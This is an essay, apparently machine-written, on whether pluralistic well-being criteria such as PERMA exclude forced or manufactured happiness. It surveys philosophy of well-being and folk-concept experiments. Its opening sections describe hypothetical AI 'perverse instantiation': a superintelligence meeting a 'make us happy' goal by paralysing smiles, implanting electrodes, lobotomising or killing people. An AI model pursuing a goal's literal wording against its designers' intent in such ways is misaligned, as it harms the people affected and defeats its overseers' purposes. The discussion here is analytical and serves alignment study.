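# Does a pluralistic measure of well-being rule out forced or manufactured happiness?

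## The claim and the cases it is meant to settle

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, proposed to judge every action by whether it tends to increase or reduce happiness. A well-known problem with the goal "make people happy" is that someone with enough power who took it literally could meet it by putting electrodes in people's brains, drugging them, or lobotomizing them, which means cutting the connections of the brain's frontal lobes. One proposed repair is to aim for well-being instead. Happiness here means a state of mind that consists of good feeling, little bad feeling, and satisfaction with one's life. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it may include much more than happiness. If well-being has several parts, including friendship and a sense of purpose, then stimulating the pleasure centres of someone's brain provides at most one part.

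Aliman and Kester (2019) propose this repair in one paragraph of *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, as part of a larger proposal about how to write goals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can handle most of the problems people can. Whether the repair works is mainly an ethical question, though the cases that test it come from writers on AI.

### The smile, the electrode and the lobotomy

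The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two most familiar cases in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted to know what a machine much cleverer than people would do with a badly worded goal, and he used the term "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal as worded but in a way its designers would reject. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, mentions genies and King Midas as forerunners of the idea.

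Bostrom starts with a machine given the goal "make us smile". The designers presumably want it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beam because that is easier. If the designers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, the machine could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them and get the same result, as John Danaher recounts in a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In another of Bostrom's examples, the goal is "make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leaves the current on. Each ban rules out only one method, and some of the remaining methods are ones nobody has thought of, so a designer who lists forbidden methods never knows when the list is complete.

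Bostrom grants that a machine clever enough to do any of this would know what we meant. But its goal is to make us happy, and nobody gave it the separate goal of doing what its designers had in mind. Danaher reports Richard Loosemore's criticism that this picture assumes one style of AI design, which developers need not follow. Danaher himself finds it hard to say how seriously to take such outlandish possibilities. Aliman and Kester also doubt that perverse instantiation is a general truth about machine intelligence. Even if these doubts are justified, the same ethical question would arise about a health ministry with the same instruction, the same powers and no scruples.

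The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), gives a grimmer list of ways to meet the goal of making all people happy: killing everyone, so that nobody is left to be unhappy; forcibly lobotomising every man, woman and child; surgically fixing smiles on all faces; or giving everyone a daily cocktail of drugs. The electrode has a real precedent from the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner implanted wires in the brains of rats and let the animals give themselves small shocks by pressing a lever. According to Yampolskiy, the rats pressed without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost interest in food, water and sleep, and died early.

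People who think about AI had already argued about smiles. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that designers train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then use what those machines learned as the basic values of more powerful ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a machine capable of this would be far too good at recognising people to make that mistake.

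### What Aliman and Kester argue

Aliman and Kester discuss four of these cases: Bostrom's paralysed smile and electrodes, and Yampolskiy's killing and lobotomies. They leave out the smile surgery and the drugs. They think these cases involve two separate faults, one in the wording of the goal and one in the detached standpoint from which people assign value to outcomes. The argument about well-being deals only with the wording.

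Aliman and Kester argue that "happiness" is a highly ambiguous word, but that psychologists have studied extensively what it covers, and a designer who consulted them might conclude that humanity wants something closer to well-being from a very powerful machine. Psychologists describe well-being as having several parts. Martin Seligman's account, PERMA, has five: positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in what one does), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Another account, subjective well-being, has three: frequent good feeling, infrequent bad feeling and life satisfaction. Aliman and Kester hold that happiness is only one part of well-being in both accounts. They also cite a remark by the psychologists Ed Diener and Robert Biswas-Diener that people need to be happy for the right reasons. Aliman and Kester conclude that it is "implausible" that the smile, electrode and lobotomy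 cases would have met a pluralistic criterion like PERMA, meaning a standard of well-being with several elements, none of which reduces to the others.

This conclusion is modest and easy to overstate, because "implausible" is weaker than "impossible". Aliman and Kester are judging what is likely, and they don't examine what would happen to each of the five elements in a person with an electrode in the brain. They also leave the killing case out of the sentence, with good reason, since they go on to construct killing cases of their own that the richer goal does not rule out.

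The claim has a further limit, which they don't discuss. It concerns criteria "like PERMA", and it is much less clear that they could have made it about subjective well-being, which they introduce alongside PERMA. Every component of subjective well-being is a feeling or judgement of the person concerned, so a current that produced constant pleasure and contentment might supply them all. If a pluralistic criterion does rule out the electrode, it seems to do so because of which items are on its list, and having several of them may not help.

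The paralysed smile is also odd evidence, because nobody in it is happy. The machine's goal was to make people smile, and it produced that sign of happiness without the happiness itself. Someone who believes that pleasure is the only good would reject the result as quickly as a pluralist would, and anyone who measured how people felt would discover the failure at once. The case does illustrate a risk in measuring happiness. *Frequently Answered Questions*, Diener's primer for reporters, lists electrical recording from the facial muscles among the available biological measures of subjective well-being. A researcher who relied on that alone could easily be fooled by Bostrom's second version, in which the machine drives the smile from the brain.

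The killing case also contains no happy people, because nobody is left alive in it. Whether the lobotomy case contains any is a medical question about what lobotomy does to a person's feelings. People would most clearly feel good in the cases of the electrodes and of the drugs that Aliman and Kester passed over, so these cases test whether it helps to measure more than feeling.

### "For the right reasons"

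The remark that Aliman and Kester quote reads in full: "happiness alone is not enough; people need to be happy for the right reasons". It comes from *Happiness* (2008), a popular book by the father and son Diener and Biswas-Diener. The book's epilogue on the science of happiness has a related section headed "Feeling Good, but for the Right Reasons".

The opening chapter makes their meaning fairly plain. Their main idea is "psychological wealth", which they describe as happiness and satisfaction *due to* positive attitudes, intimate relationships, spirituality and engagement with meaningful goals. On this reading, the right reasons are the four things listed after "due to". A longer list of components adds engaging work, physical and mental health and enough money to meet one's needs, and the authors think a life suffers if any component is missing. They also think that people who pursue only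 happiness, without spirituality and meaning, may become hedonists who never find true well-being. King Midas appears here too, as a man who gained gold and lost his daughter. The chapter also describes Art Kramer, a psychologist who studied the effects of thin air on Mount McKinley. He turned back a short walk from the summit and did not mind, because he liked the climbing itself.

Diener and Biswas-Diener offer their account of psychological wealth as advice to readers about how to run their own lives, and compare it to holding a balanced portfolio. They were not thinking about a third party who installs happiness in people, and their account does not settle whether happiness from an electrode would have no value or just less value. One passage even seems to count against ruling such happiness out. They ask what more you would want if you experience your life as wonderful, and a person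 with a permanent current in the pleasure centres might experience life that way.

The two sources also use "happiness" differently. Diener and Biswas-Diener use it as the everyday name for subjective well-being, so for them it already includes being satisfied with one's life. Aliman and Kester treat happiness as one part of subjective well-being. Under Diener and Biswas-Diener's own definition, their remark means that even subjective well-being, with all its components, is not enough. That supports the move to a longer list such as PERMA, and it counts against treating subjective well-being as an equally good replacement for happiness. It would be fair not to rely too much on the wording, though, since the book's list of components also includes "life satisfaction and happiness" as if they were two things.

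Diener makes the same point in his primer, where he calls high subjective well-being necessary for the good life but not sufficient, because people also value other things. *Advances and Open Questions in the Science of Subjective Well-Being* (Diener and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers in the field accept that subjective well-being is only one facet of well-being, the one that captures how people evaluate their own lives.

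### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers study what well-being as a whole consists of, and they also call it welfare or prudential value. Chris Heathwood, a philosopher, separates it from the broader idea of a good life, because a life can be morally admirable and still go badly for the person who lives it. Theories of well-being mostly fall into three families, which have different implications for the electrode. Hedonists think well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, so for them the patient's life goes very well if the current gives strong and lasting pleasure. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Few people want electrodes, which counts against them, but a machine that can alter brains can also alter what people want. Yampolskiy points out that people strongly prefer changing the world to fit their values over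 having their values changed to fit the world, and that a machine could modify this preference too. A desire theorist therefore has to decide whether to count the patient's wants from before the operation or after it. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, so for them a contented patient with no friends is still missing something good.

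A pluralistic criterion fits best with an objective list but doesn't require one. Its several elements could all be feelings. A hedonist could also use PERMA as a checklist of what usually brings pleasure, while denying that anything on it except the pleasure is good in itself.

### What a criterion is for, and what it looks at

The hedonist with the checklist uses PERMA to measure how people are doing. An objective-list theorist might use the same five elements to define what is good for people. Aliman and Kester want something of this kind as a goal for a powerful machine to pursue as far as it can. A criterion can work well in one of these roles and badly in another.

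Exam marks are useless as a definition of education, since hardly anyone thinks education consists in good marks, but they are a tolerable measure of it because pupils who have learned more usually score higher. They can quickly go wrong as a target. Yampolskiy cites the finding that when teachers' salaries depended on pupils' test results, teachers joined in the cheating. Something similar could happen with well-being. If people with close friends usually find their lives meaningful, a psychologist can rely on that connection when designing a questionnaire, but a machine that maximises the score need not preserve it. So even if PERMA correctly classifies the electrode, the lobotomy and the smile, it might fail as a goal, because a machine pursuing it can look for methods that nobody has listed.

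Yudkowsky has a related worry about lists that are nearly complete. In a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, he compares a goal that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar. He imagines beings with almost all human values but very little capacity for boredom, who might spend most of their resources replaying one best experience. This is a reason to add more elements to the list, and to worry that an important one is still missing.

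A criterion can apply to the outcome, which is the state people end up in, or to the route, which is what somebody did to bring them there. The phrase "forced lobotomy" covers both, since the brain damage is part of the outcome and the force is part of the route. Suppose two patients had the same operation for unbearable pain and are now in the same condition, but one asked for it and surgeons held the other down. The two score equally on a criterion that counts only their present condition, unless fear or resentment in the second patient shows up as worse feeling or damaged relationships. An operation that also erased the memory would remove even that difference. Subjective well-being is especially vulnerable to this problem because Diener makes the person the sole judge of whether their life is going well, and in these cases somebody has operated on that person's brain.

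People seem to value how a result came about as well as the result itself. Aliman and Kester cite research on "procedural utility" that found this, and their own remedy builds on it. The remark about right reasons is partly about this too. In the reading-group notes, the manufactured smile is a problem because the machine acts on muscles or neurochemicals and bypasses "the bits of the world that usually make them happy". Someone who is happy for the right reasons is presumably happy because of those bits of the world, such as a friend or a piece of work that went well. Two people could feel exactly the same but differ in whether their happiness comes from such things.

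## What would make a reason for happiness the right one

Philosophers who think this difference matters disagree about what it is. Some think the problem with manufactured happiness is that the person is happy about things that aren't true. Others think people can be happy about something real that doesn't merit it, or that the happiness isn't truly theirs because someone else has decided what will make them content. On another view, facts can justify a feeling much as evidence justifies a belief, and a drug can produce the feeling without the justification. These views have the same implications for most of ordinary life but different ones for electrodes, lobotomies and mood drugs.

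### The experience machine

Much of the discussion goes back to a few paragraphs by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he asked readers to imagine a device that could give them any experience they wanted. Scientists would stimulate your brain so that you thought you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and in the tank you would believe they were real. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. If all that matters is how life feels from the inside, you have no reason to refuse. Nozick thought we would refuse, and concluded that something else matters to us. He was guessing how people would answer, but researchers have since asked them in surveys.

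His explanation is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. That is why he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". He adds that the machine confines us to a world that people have made, when many of us want contact with something deeper. He then imagines better machines. A transformation machine would give you whatever character you liked, and a result machine would bring about in the world whatever you would have achieved. These also disturb him, because he thinks they live our lives for us.

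In 1989 Nozick made his question more exact, asking whether a whole life on the machine would be as good as a life can get, rather than whether to try it for an afternoon or whether it would be better than a life of torture. He also gave an example without the machine. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics snicker behind his back, his partner has affairs, his children detest him, and he never finds out. Few of us would wish this life on our own children, however pleasant it felt. The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), sums up Nozick's view of the good life as "you have to be in contact with reality".

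It is less clear how much the thought experiment proves. Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), wonders whether it works as "a kind of Rorschach test", since readers find such different arguments in it. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, points out that people have too many reasons to stay out of the tank. The power might fail, or the operators might turn out to be sadists. If we stipulate these dangers away, we are choosing in a world so unlike ours that we may learn little from the choice about how to live in this one. Sumner also thinks it would be puritanical to claim that an evening of virtual reality always makes a life worse. Even so, he accepts that well-being can't consist only of states of mind. People feel hurt and angry when they learn that their achievements, or other people's feelings for them, were an elaborate deception, and he sees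 no way to explain this unless they had cared about how things were as well as how things seemed.

Nozick's argument can apply to the electrode in two ways. A patient with a permanent current does nothing, has little character left and is in touch with almost nothing, so her life lacks several things that Nozick thinks we want. That is a reason for a longer list of goods, and her happiness could still count in full as one of them. Alternatively, her happiness might be worth less because of its source. The phrase "happy for the right reasons" suggests this stronger claim, which PERMA doesn't include, since positive emotion is one of its five elements regardless of what causes the emotion.

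### A discount for falsehood

Feldman tried to build the stronger claim into hedonism. He thinks the pleasure that matters for well-being is an attitude rather than a sensation. People take pleasure *in* something, such as the fact that their children are thriving, and we can ask whether that something is so. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, states a simple rule for this, which he adapts from Feldman's book *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). Let I be the intensity of a pleasure, S the state of affairs the person is pleased about, and W the amount that the pleasure adds to the person's well-being. Then:

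W = I, if S is actual

W = n × I, if S is not actual

Here n is a fraction well below one, and a person's well-being over a whole life is the sum of these amounts.

Suppose n is 0.1. A woman who takes pleasure of intensity 10 in her husband's love gets 10 if he loves her and 1 if he is pretending, though she feels exactly the same. But a machine could make up for the discount by giving her more pleasures. Twenty false pleasures of intensity 10 would give her 20, leaving her better off than the one real pleasure would. Unadjusted hedonism has a similar problem with quantity. Kraut (2024) discusses the experience machine alongside J. M. E. McTaggart's puzzle about an oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. McTaggart claims that if the oyster lives long enough, perhaps thousands of years, it will have more well-being than the best human life of normal length. Setting n at zero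 would stop false pleasures from adding up, but then the deceived wife would get nothing from years of contentment.

The electrode poses a different problem because it may not involve any falsehood. Berkovski imagines enjoying what looks and tastes like a cheesecake but is really chicken in disguise. If he enjoyed the fact that he was eating cheesecake, he was wrong and the discount applies. If he enjoyed only the taste, he really did have that taste and could not be deceived about it. Pleasure from a current in the brain seems similar to pleasure in the taste. On Feldman's theory, as a review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* explains, a sensation is a sensory pleasure only because the person takes pleasure in having it. The patient takes pleasure in a sensation she is really having, so her pleasure counts in full. Someone might instead say that this kind of pleasure is about nothing, but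 then there is no S to check, and the rule gives no reason to discount it.

Most of the other cases pass too. A lobotomised patient who enjoys his dinner is really eating it. A man who takes a mood drug during his divorce may know every fact about the divorce and not mind. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a pill that simulates the joy of scientific discovery. He says he would never take it, however much fun it was, because for him the full value requires both a real discovery and somebody who takes joy in it. If the pill convinces its users that they have discovered something, the rule discounts their joy. If it gives them only the feeling, and they know that, the rule does not discount it. A truth condition therefore excludes the happiness of the experience machine and of the man with the unfaithful partner, but it misses most of the ways of making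 people happy that caused the worry.

### Pleasure in what deserves it

In another of Feldman's versions, pleasure counts for more when its object deserves it and for less when it doesn't. Berkovski finds a forerunner of this in Aristotle, and his formula for Aristotle's view shows how the adjustment could work. It multiplies the intensity of the pleasure by a number that is above one if the activity is good, between zero and one if it is neutral, and below zero if it is bad. With made-up numbers, pleasure of intensity 10 in looking after a friend might be worth 15, the same pleasure in popping bubble wrap might be worth 2, and the same pleasure in torturing a cat might be worth −10, so the torturer is worse off for enjoying it.

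This reduces the value of the electrode if a sensation produced by a current deserves little enjoyment. But it is hard to say why that sensation would deserve less enjoyment than the sensation of a hot bath. Sumner lists hot baths among the ordinary physical pleasures, along with massages and scratching an itch, and he thinks hedonists are right that we typically like these just because of how they feel. Someone could reply that the bather chose the bath, or that a bath leaves the rest of the evening free for other things. These differences are real, but neither concerns the object of the pleasure.

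The formula gives a mixed result for the lobotomy. The pleasures of a patient who can still enjoy only food and sunshine count for something, because those things deserve some enjoyment, and the formula has no term for what he can no longer enjoy. The result for a mood drug depends on what it makes a person cheerful about. Someone who becomes cheerful about good work and a good marriage scores high, while someone who becomes cheerful about trivialities scores low.

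Somebody also has to decide what deserves pleasure and how much. Berkovski develops an objection that G. E. Moore made against John Stuart Mill in 1903. If two equally intense pleasures add different amounts to a person's life, something other than pleasure must account for the difference. Berkovski concludes that adjusted hedonism differs only verbally from Aristotle's view, on which pleasure is one good among several. That is a problem for Feldman, but not for people who aren't committed to hedonism. If Berkovski is right, anyone who thinks happiness needs a suitable ground already believes in more than one good. The extra good just changes how much happiness counts, instead of getting its own score. Multiplying therefore reduces the electrode patient's happiness score of 10, whereas adding up separate scores for the items on a list leaves it at 10 and takes points away only on other items.

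### Happiness that is informed and one's own

Sumner wanted a theory that lets people decide for themselves what is worth enjoying, which a desert adjustment does not. He gave one in his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*. Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008) explains and criticises his theory. Sumner holds that well-being is "authentic happiness", meaning that people are doing well if they are satisfied with their lives and their satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

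By Sumner's standard, people know enough when no new information would change how they evaluate their lives. Berkovski's more formal version requires a belief to be true if the person would stop thinking their life was going well on coming to believe the opposite. The person may be wrong about anything else. People may have the facts right and still fail the autonomy condition. Sumner says we hesitate to accept the satisfaction that a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife reports because such people "have never had the opportunity to form their own values". On Petersen's reading, satisfaction does not count if it results from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

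Sumner leaves more to the individual than Feldman does. A businessman who discovers that his family and colleagues have deceived him for years may say that the whole thing was a farce, or that those years were great anyway. Sumner thinks the only right answer is the one the businessman gives. Berkovski's formula would discount the years whichever he says.

A forced electrode fails Sumner's test, but only because of the autonomy condition. The information condition does not exclude it, because the patient may know that she has a wire in her head, and a strong enough current would keep her satisfied whatever she learned. Her satisfaction does not depend on any belief that could be false. The autonomy condition excludes the happiness of someone who was wired up against her will, but it apparently accepts the happiness of someone who thought hard about the wire and asked for it. Two people with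 the same current can therefore have different levels of well-being because of how they came to have it, a result that neither of Feldman's adjustments gives.

Sumner reports in his 1992 paper that patients who had a lobotomy for severe pain often said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. He takes this to show that suffering, rather than the sensation of pain, makes a life go worse, so a patient who asked for the operation might well have gained from it. A forced lobotomy that destroys the patient's ability to reflect is a more awkward case. Sumner applies his two conditions only to people with the capacity to meet them. For creatures without that capacity, it is enough that they find their lives agreeable. A patient with severe enough brain damage seems to fall into this group, so his contentment would count in full, whereas it would fail the test if the surgeon had left his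 judgement intact. Sumner could hold a damaged adult to the standard of the person he used to be, but he would need a reason to treat that adult differently from a child with the same abilities.

Other philosophers have disagreed about a very similar case. In *Subjective theories of well-being*, Heathwood (2014) recounts Thomas Nagel's example, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Nagel thinks the man has suffered a misfortune, even though he does not mind his condition. Some philosophers who base well-being on people's own attitudes accept that such a life can be good for the person living it, but add that they need not call it excellent or morally good. The US President's Council on Bioethics (2003) shared Nagel's intuition when it discussed dementia. It wrote that however cheerful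 someone with Alzheimer's disease may be, we hesitate to call him happy because, in an important sense, he is no longer there as himself.

Petersen objects to how Sumner's theory treats suffering. A stranger points a toy gun at you, says he will kill you when he has counted to ten, counts, and walks away. Your terror rests on the false belief that the gun is real, so on Sumner's theory you are not badly off during those ten seconds, which is very hard to accept. The terror of those seconds would give a government that adopted the theory no reason to prevent such hoaxes. The natural repair is to apply the theory's conditions to happiness but not to suffering. Theories of this type would still face a general difficulty that Jennifer Hawkins describes in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*. They have to sort sound attitudes from flawed ones and yet give the individual the final say.

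### Feelings that fit

Near the end of his 1989 discussion, Nozick writes that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Guy Kahane's *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* (2011) works out what "fitting" might mean. It distinguishes hedonic reasons, which are reasons to do whatever makes us feel better, from affective reasons, which are reasons to feel something. A death gives us an affective reason to grieve and a hedonic reason to avoid grieving. Kahane thinks we usually give priority to the affective reason. Few people would think it right to take a nice holiday if it would prevent them from grieving for someone they loved. Affective reasons also don't depend on what the feeling leads to. A dying person can have reason to feel regret, or satisfaction with her life, even when she can no longer do anything about it.

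On this account, a mood drug can go wrong by making people feel good when they have reason to feel bad. It can also give them the feeling they have reason to have, but from an unrelated cause, so that they conform to the reason without responding to it. Kahane explains this with a parallel about belief. If you came to believe something by taking a pill, your belief might be true, but it would not be justified, because you would not hold it on the basis of evidence. Similarly, someone whose life is going well ought to feel happy, but if she takes a mood drug, she may feel happy because of the drug rather than because her life is going well.

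She passes all the other tests. Her pleasure in her work and her marriage is about real things that deserve it, she knows the relevant facts, and she chose to take the drug. Only someone who asks whether she is responding to her good fortune will find anything wrong. The man who takes the drug to get through his divorce may also be well informed, free of coercion and under no illusions. Kahane still thinks it seems wrong for him to take the drug if his unhappiness was in proportion to his loss.

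The Council had much the same worry. It feared that new drugs could end up "severing the link between feelings of happiness and our actions and experiences", and warned of "fraudulent happiness". It observed that people who win by cheating seldom stop wishing they had won fairly. But the Council was not objecting to every happiness with a chemical cause, since it also expected the drugs to greatly help people with chronic depression or traumatic memories by repairing their capacity for a normal and fitting emotional life.

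When applied to the electrode, Kahane's account at first has the same gap as the truth test. He thinks physical pleasure does not respond to reasons, and that nobody can sensibly criticise a person for not enjoying a meal. If the current produces a purely physical pleasure, that pleasure is neither fitting nor unfitting. But the patient also has friends who fall ill and children who do well, and a strong enough current would presumably block whatever she might have felt about them. Kahane's account gives grounds for criticising her lack of these emotions, though not the pleasure she has. The same applies to a lobotomised patient's dulled emotions. Kahane seems to think that a person who can't grieve can still have a reason to, since he gives the example of someone whose inhibitions prevent grief.

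Kahane raises this worry but argues that it is not a persuasive objection to mood enhancers. First, conforming to a reason may be better than ignoring it. If your upbringing makes it impossible for you to believe in evolution despite overwhelming evidence, coming to believe it by taking a pill might be better than not believing it at all. Second, the drugs may do more than make people feel happier. They act on mood, a person's general orientation, and might make it easier to notice good things and respond to them. Kahane treats this as partly an empirical question and leaves it open.

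These points don't help with the man who is serene about his divorce. For that case, Kahane argues that reasons to feel good about what is good generally have priority over reasons to feel bad about what is bad. There is so much misery in the world that people would live in grim sadness if their feelings matched it, and most of us think that would be the wrong response. He doesn't argue for this priority enough, and he limits it himself, since he does not admire someone who smiles brightly while loved ones are dying. He also points out that our emotions are already poor guides to what matters. Genes partly determine how cheerful people are, and studies found that people largely return to their usual mood even after bereavement or severe disability. So a drug may improve a person's responses overall. But he concedes in a note that people do not always adapt completely to severe disability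 and that close relationships seem to have lasting effects, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in his main text.

Kahane's replies justify a drug that leaves people able to feel sad at a funeral, but they would not justify a current that kept someone equally blissful at funerals and weddings. By his reasoning, the important difference between an antidepressant and an electrode is how far the person's feelings still vary with what happens. But someone could control the current so that it rose with good news and fell with bad news. The patient's feelings would then closely match her reasons, and I see no quick way for a defender of fit to decide whether she was responding to events through the device, as people hear through a cochlear implant, or whether the device was responding for her.

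### The hedonist's reply

Kahane says in a note that he will not consider whether responding properly to affective reasons contributes to a person's well-being. This leaves hedonists free to agree that the electrode patient's happiness is unfitting and still maintain that her life is going very well for her. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood describes a student, Korva, who becomes a vegetarian for good moral reasons, enjoys her meals less, drifts away from her friends and loses some of her health. Her life is morally better than it would have been, but worse for her. Heathwood thinks we can also judge lives by how meaningful they are and how much excellence they contain, and that these too can diverge from well-being. A hedonist can therefore explain our horror at the electrode as a reaction to a life without meaning or excellence. Separating these from well-being would also be a problem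 for PERMA as a list of what well-being consists in, because two of its five elements are meaning and accomplishment.

Matthew Silverstein admits in *In Defense of Happiness*, his reply to Nozick, that hedonism is out of favour, but there is a positive case for it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain. If that is how we know pleasure is good, its cause seems irrelevant to its goodness. Mendola (2006) argues in *Intuitive hedonism* that common intuition supports hedonism on balance, contrary to what most philosophers assume. Berkovski gives an example that appeals to intuition in this way before turning to the objections. Silvio develops a cancer that causes no symptoms, and dies in a car accident without knowing about it. The tumours don't seem to have made his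 life go worse for him. A hedonist would say the same about an affair that his wife concealed perfectly.

Hedonists can also explain why so many people disagree about the affair. Petersen, drawing on Feldman, suggests that people fail to imagine a perfect deception. In real life the businessman would probably find out and be miserable, and this expectation affects our judgement even when the example rules it out. Petersen adds that if the businessman preferred not to know, more people would be reluctant to deny that he was doing well. Berkovski is unconvinced that people fail to imagine the deception, and he is probably right. Life is short and some illusions do last until death, so people can picture one without resorting to science fiction.

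Another argument concerns what it means for life to go well "for you". In the comments on *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009), someone who co-wrote a paper under discussion there considers people who mock you so subtly that you never notice or suffer for it. He and his co-authors hold that this does not reduce your well-being, because it is hard to make sense of how life is going "for you" without reference to your experience. Sumner accepts much of this. He thinks nothing can make your life go better or worse unless it affects your experience. But it follows only that experience is necessary for well-being, and a hedonist needs it to be sufficient. One can agree that a good marriage does nothing for a man who never experiences it, and still think that a man who only seems to have one is missing something.

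Anyone who remains a hedonist can still condemn wiring people up by force, but only on grounds other than how well the patient's life goes for her afterwards.

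## What people count as happiness when they are asked

Hedonists and their critics both appeal to what people would ordinarily say, and for a long time each side assumed that people would agree with it. Feldman doubted that anyone who hasn't studied philosophy uses "happy" to mean that a person's life is going well. Philippa Foot thought it clear that a Nazi who had run a death camp and escaped to Brazil could not truly be happy, however content he felt. Since the late 2000s, researchers have asked the public about cases like these. In most of their experiments, people read a short story about someone's life and feelings and rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the person is happy. None of the stories involves a brain implant, so they are only indirect evidence about the electrode.

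### The same feelings in a different life

Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), described two versions of a woman called Maria. One has a loving family, real friends and meaningful projects. The other has no real friends and no goals beyond parties and social status. Both enjoy their days and can't think of anything they would rather be doing. People tended to agree that the first Maria was happy and to disagree that the second was. The difference was about 1.6 times the typical spread of the answers (a Cohen's *d* of 1.6, where 0.8 usually counts as large). Other participants read that Maria felt terrible and thought her life a failure, and they called her unhappy to the same degree whichever life she led. The researchers concluded that calling someone unhappy just describes her state of mind, whereas calling her happy also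 evaluates her as a person.

The two stories may have differed in more than the quality of Maria's life. A reader commenting on Joshua Knobe's blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* noticed that when the shallow Maria tells her best friend how good she feels, the friend is baffled. That could suggest that Maria is deluding herself.

Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, in *The Good in Happiness* (2014), tried to rule out explanations of this kind. They first gave 182 students a story about Richard, a doctor who often finds his work upsetting but is deeply fulfilled by it. The average rating for "Richard is happy" was 4.63 when the story had him working for the Red Cross and 3.54 when it had him working in a Nazi death camp. Since readers might have imagined different feelings in the two doctors, the next study used a single story, about a gay man named Bruce who occasionally feels guilty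 about his relationship but wants to change nothing. The 71 students who read it disagreed about whether his life was immoral. Those who considered it immoral rated him less happy than the others did (3.83 against 5.02), but their ratings of his distress were not significantly higher.

The contrast with unhappiness also held when the character felt bad throughout. Mark is never satisfied and sleeps badly. In one version he volunteers in clinics in rural Africa, and in the other he goes from nightclub to nightclub. Readers rated the two versions equally unhappy but the volunteer somewhat happier. In a further study, people were more willing to say that the clubber "isn't happy" than to say the same of the volunteer, but they agreed equally that each "is unhappy". The result is strange, and the researchers had found the prediction counterintuitive.

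Their last study matters most for manufactured happiness, because it separated the life a person leads from the life she thinks she leads. Sarah, a nurse, feels wonderful nearly all the time. In some versions she gives sick children what she believes is medicine, and in others what she believes is poison. Ten years after her death, doctors discover that the substance helped the children or that it harmed them. Of the 91 people recruited, the 81 who passed the comprehension checks rated Sarah happier if she had meant to help (6.67 against 5.38). Whether she had actually helped or harmed the children made no significant difference. People still counted a well-meaning nurse as happy when she was wrong about her life's work, so they did not apply anything like the truth condition that Feldman tried to build into hedonism.

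Phillips, Nyholm and Liao propose that being happy, in the ordinary sense, means having good states of mind that one has no moral obligation not to have, given the life one understands oneself to be living. They word it this way to include innocent pleasures such as eating ice cream, which nobody has a duty to enjoy. But the definition also seems to include pleasure produced by an electrode. If someone wires a woman up by force, that person acts wrongly but she does not, and it is hard to see why she would be morally obliged not to enjoy the current. She would probably count as happy even on this theory, which builds a moral condition into the meaning of the word.

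### Wicked, or just troubled?

Three years later, in *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the effect was a mistake that people would correct if they thought harder. They recruited 593 people, including 129 who scored as experts on happiness research. Some participants read about one character, and others compared a good and a bad version of the same character. Participants rated the good characters happier in both cases, by 6.34 to 5.44 when they saw one version and 6.48 to 5.63 when they saw both. The experts answered like everyone else, although researchers in their field define happiness purely by feelings and satisfaction.

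The effect also didn't seem to come from reluctance to credit a bad person with something good. In the second study, 125 people first watched a short lecture on research that linked happiness either to creativity and good health or to selfishness and discrimination. The lecture on selfishness and discrimination lowered people's opinion of happiness, but they still rated the bad characters far less happy. In the third study, 201 people rated either a shallow liar who uses others to get ahead or a white supremacist terrorist. They rated the terrorist happier (5.74 against 5.23). Phillips and his colleagues suggest that the relevant value may be something like meaning, which the terrorist's life has in a horrible way and the liar's lacks.

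The fifth study, with 400 people, compared moral differences with differences in fortune. When the story left out how the characters felt, people rated someone with plenty of money, a comfortable job or an exciting neighbourhood as much happier than someone without (5.76 against 2.57). When the story said both felt good and were satisfied, that gap nearly vanished (6.49 against 6.20), but a gap between morally good and bad characters remained (6.29 against 4.93). People apparently treat a good job as evidence of happiness, not as part of it. Anyone who wants accomplishment to count for its own sake therefore has to add it to happiness as a separate element, as PERMA does.

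The moral effect may instead arise because people doubt that bad characters could really feel as the stories claim. Kneer and Haybron (2023), in a draft called *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, re-examined data from people who had compared two characters. Two thirds had given both the same rating, so a minority had produced the whole difference in the averages. The bad characters' average was also well above the midpoint, so people thought them happy, if a little less so. The figures varied oddly between stories. About 80% rated a nurse who poisons children as happy as her kindly counterpart, but only about 60% did so for a janitor who steals from students to buy alcohol, and 50% for a man who abuses his niece. Participants' comments suggest that doubts about the characters' feelings help to explain this variation. One wrote that the uncle "is a very sick person and can't really be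 happy", and several took the janitor for an alcoholic.

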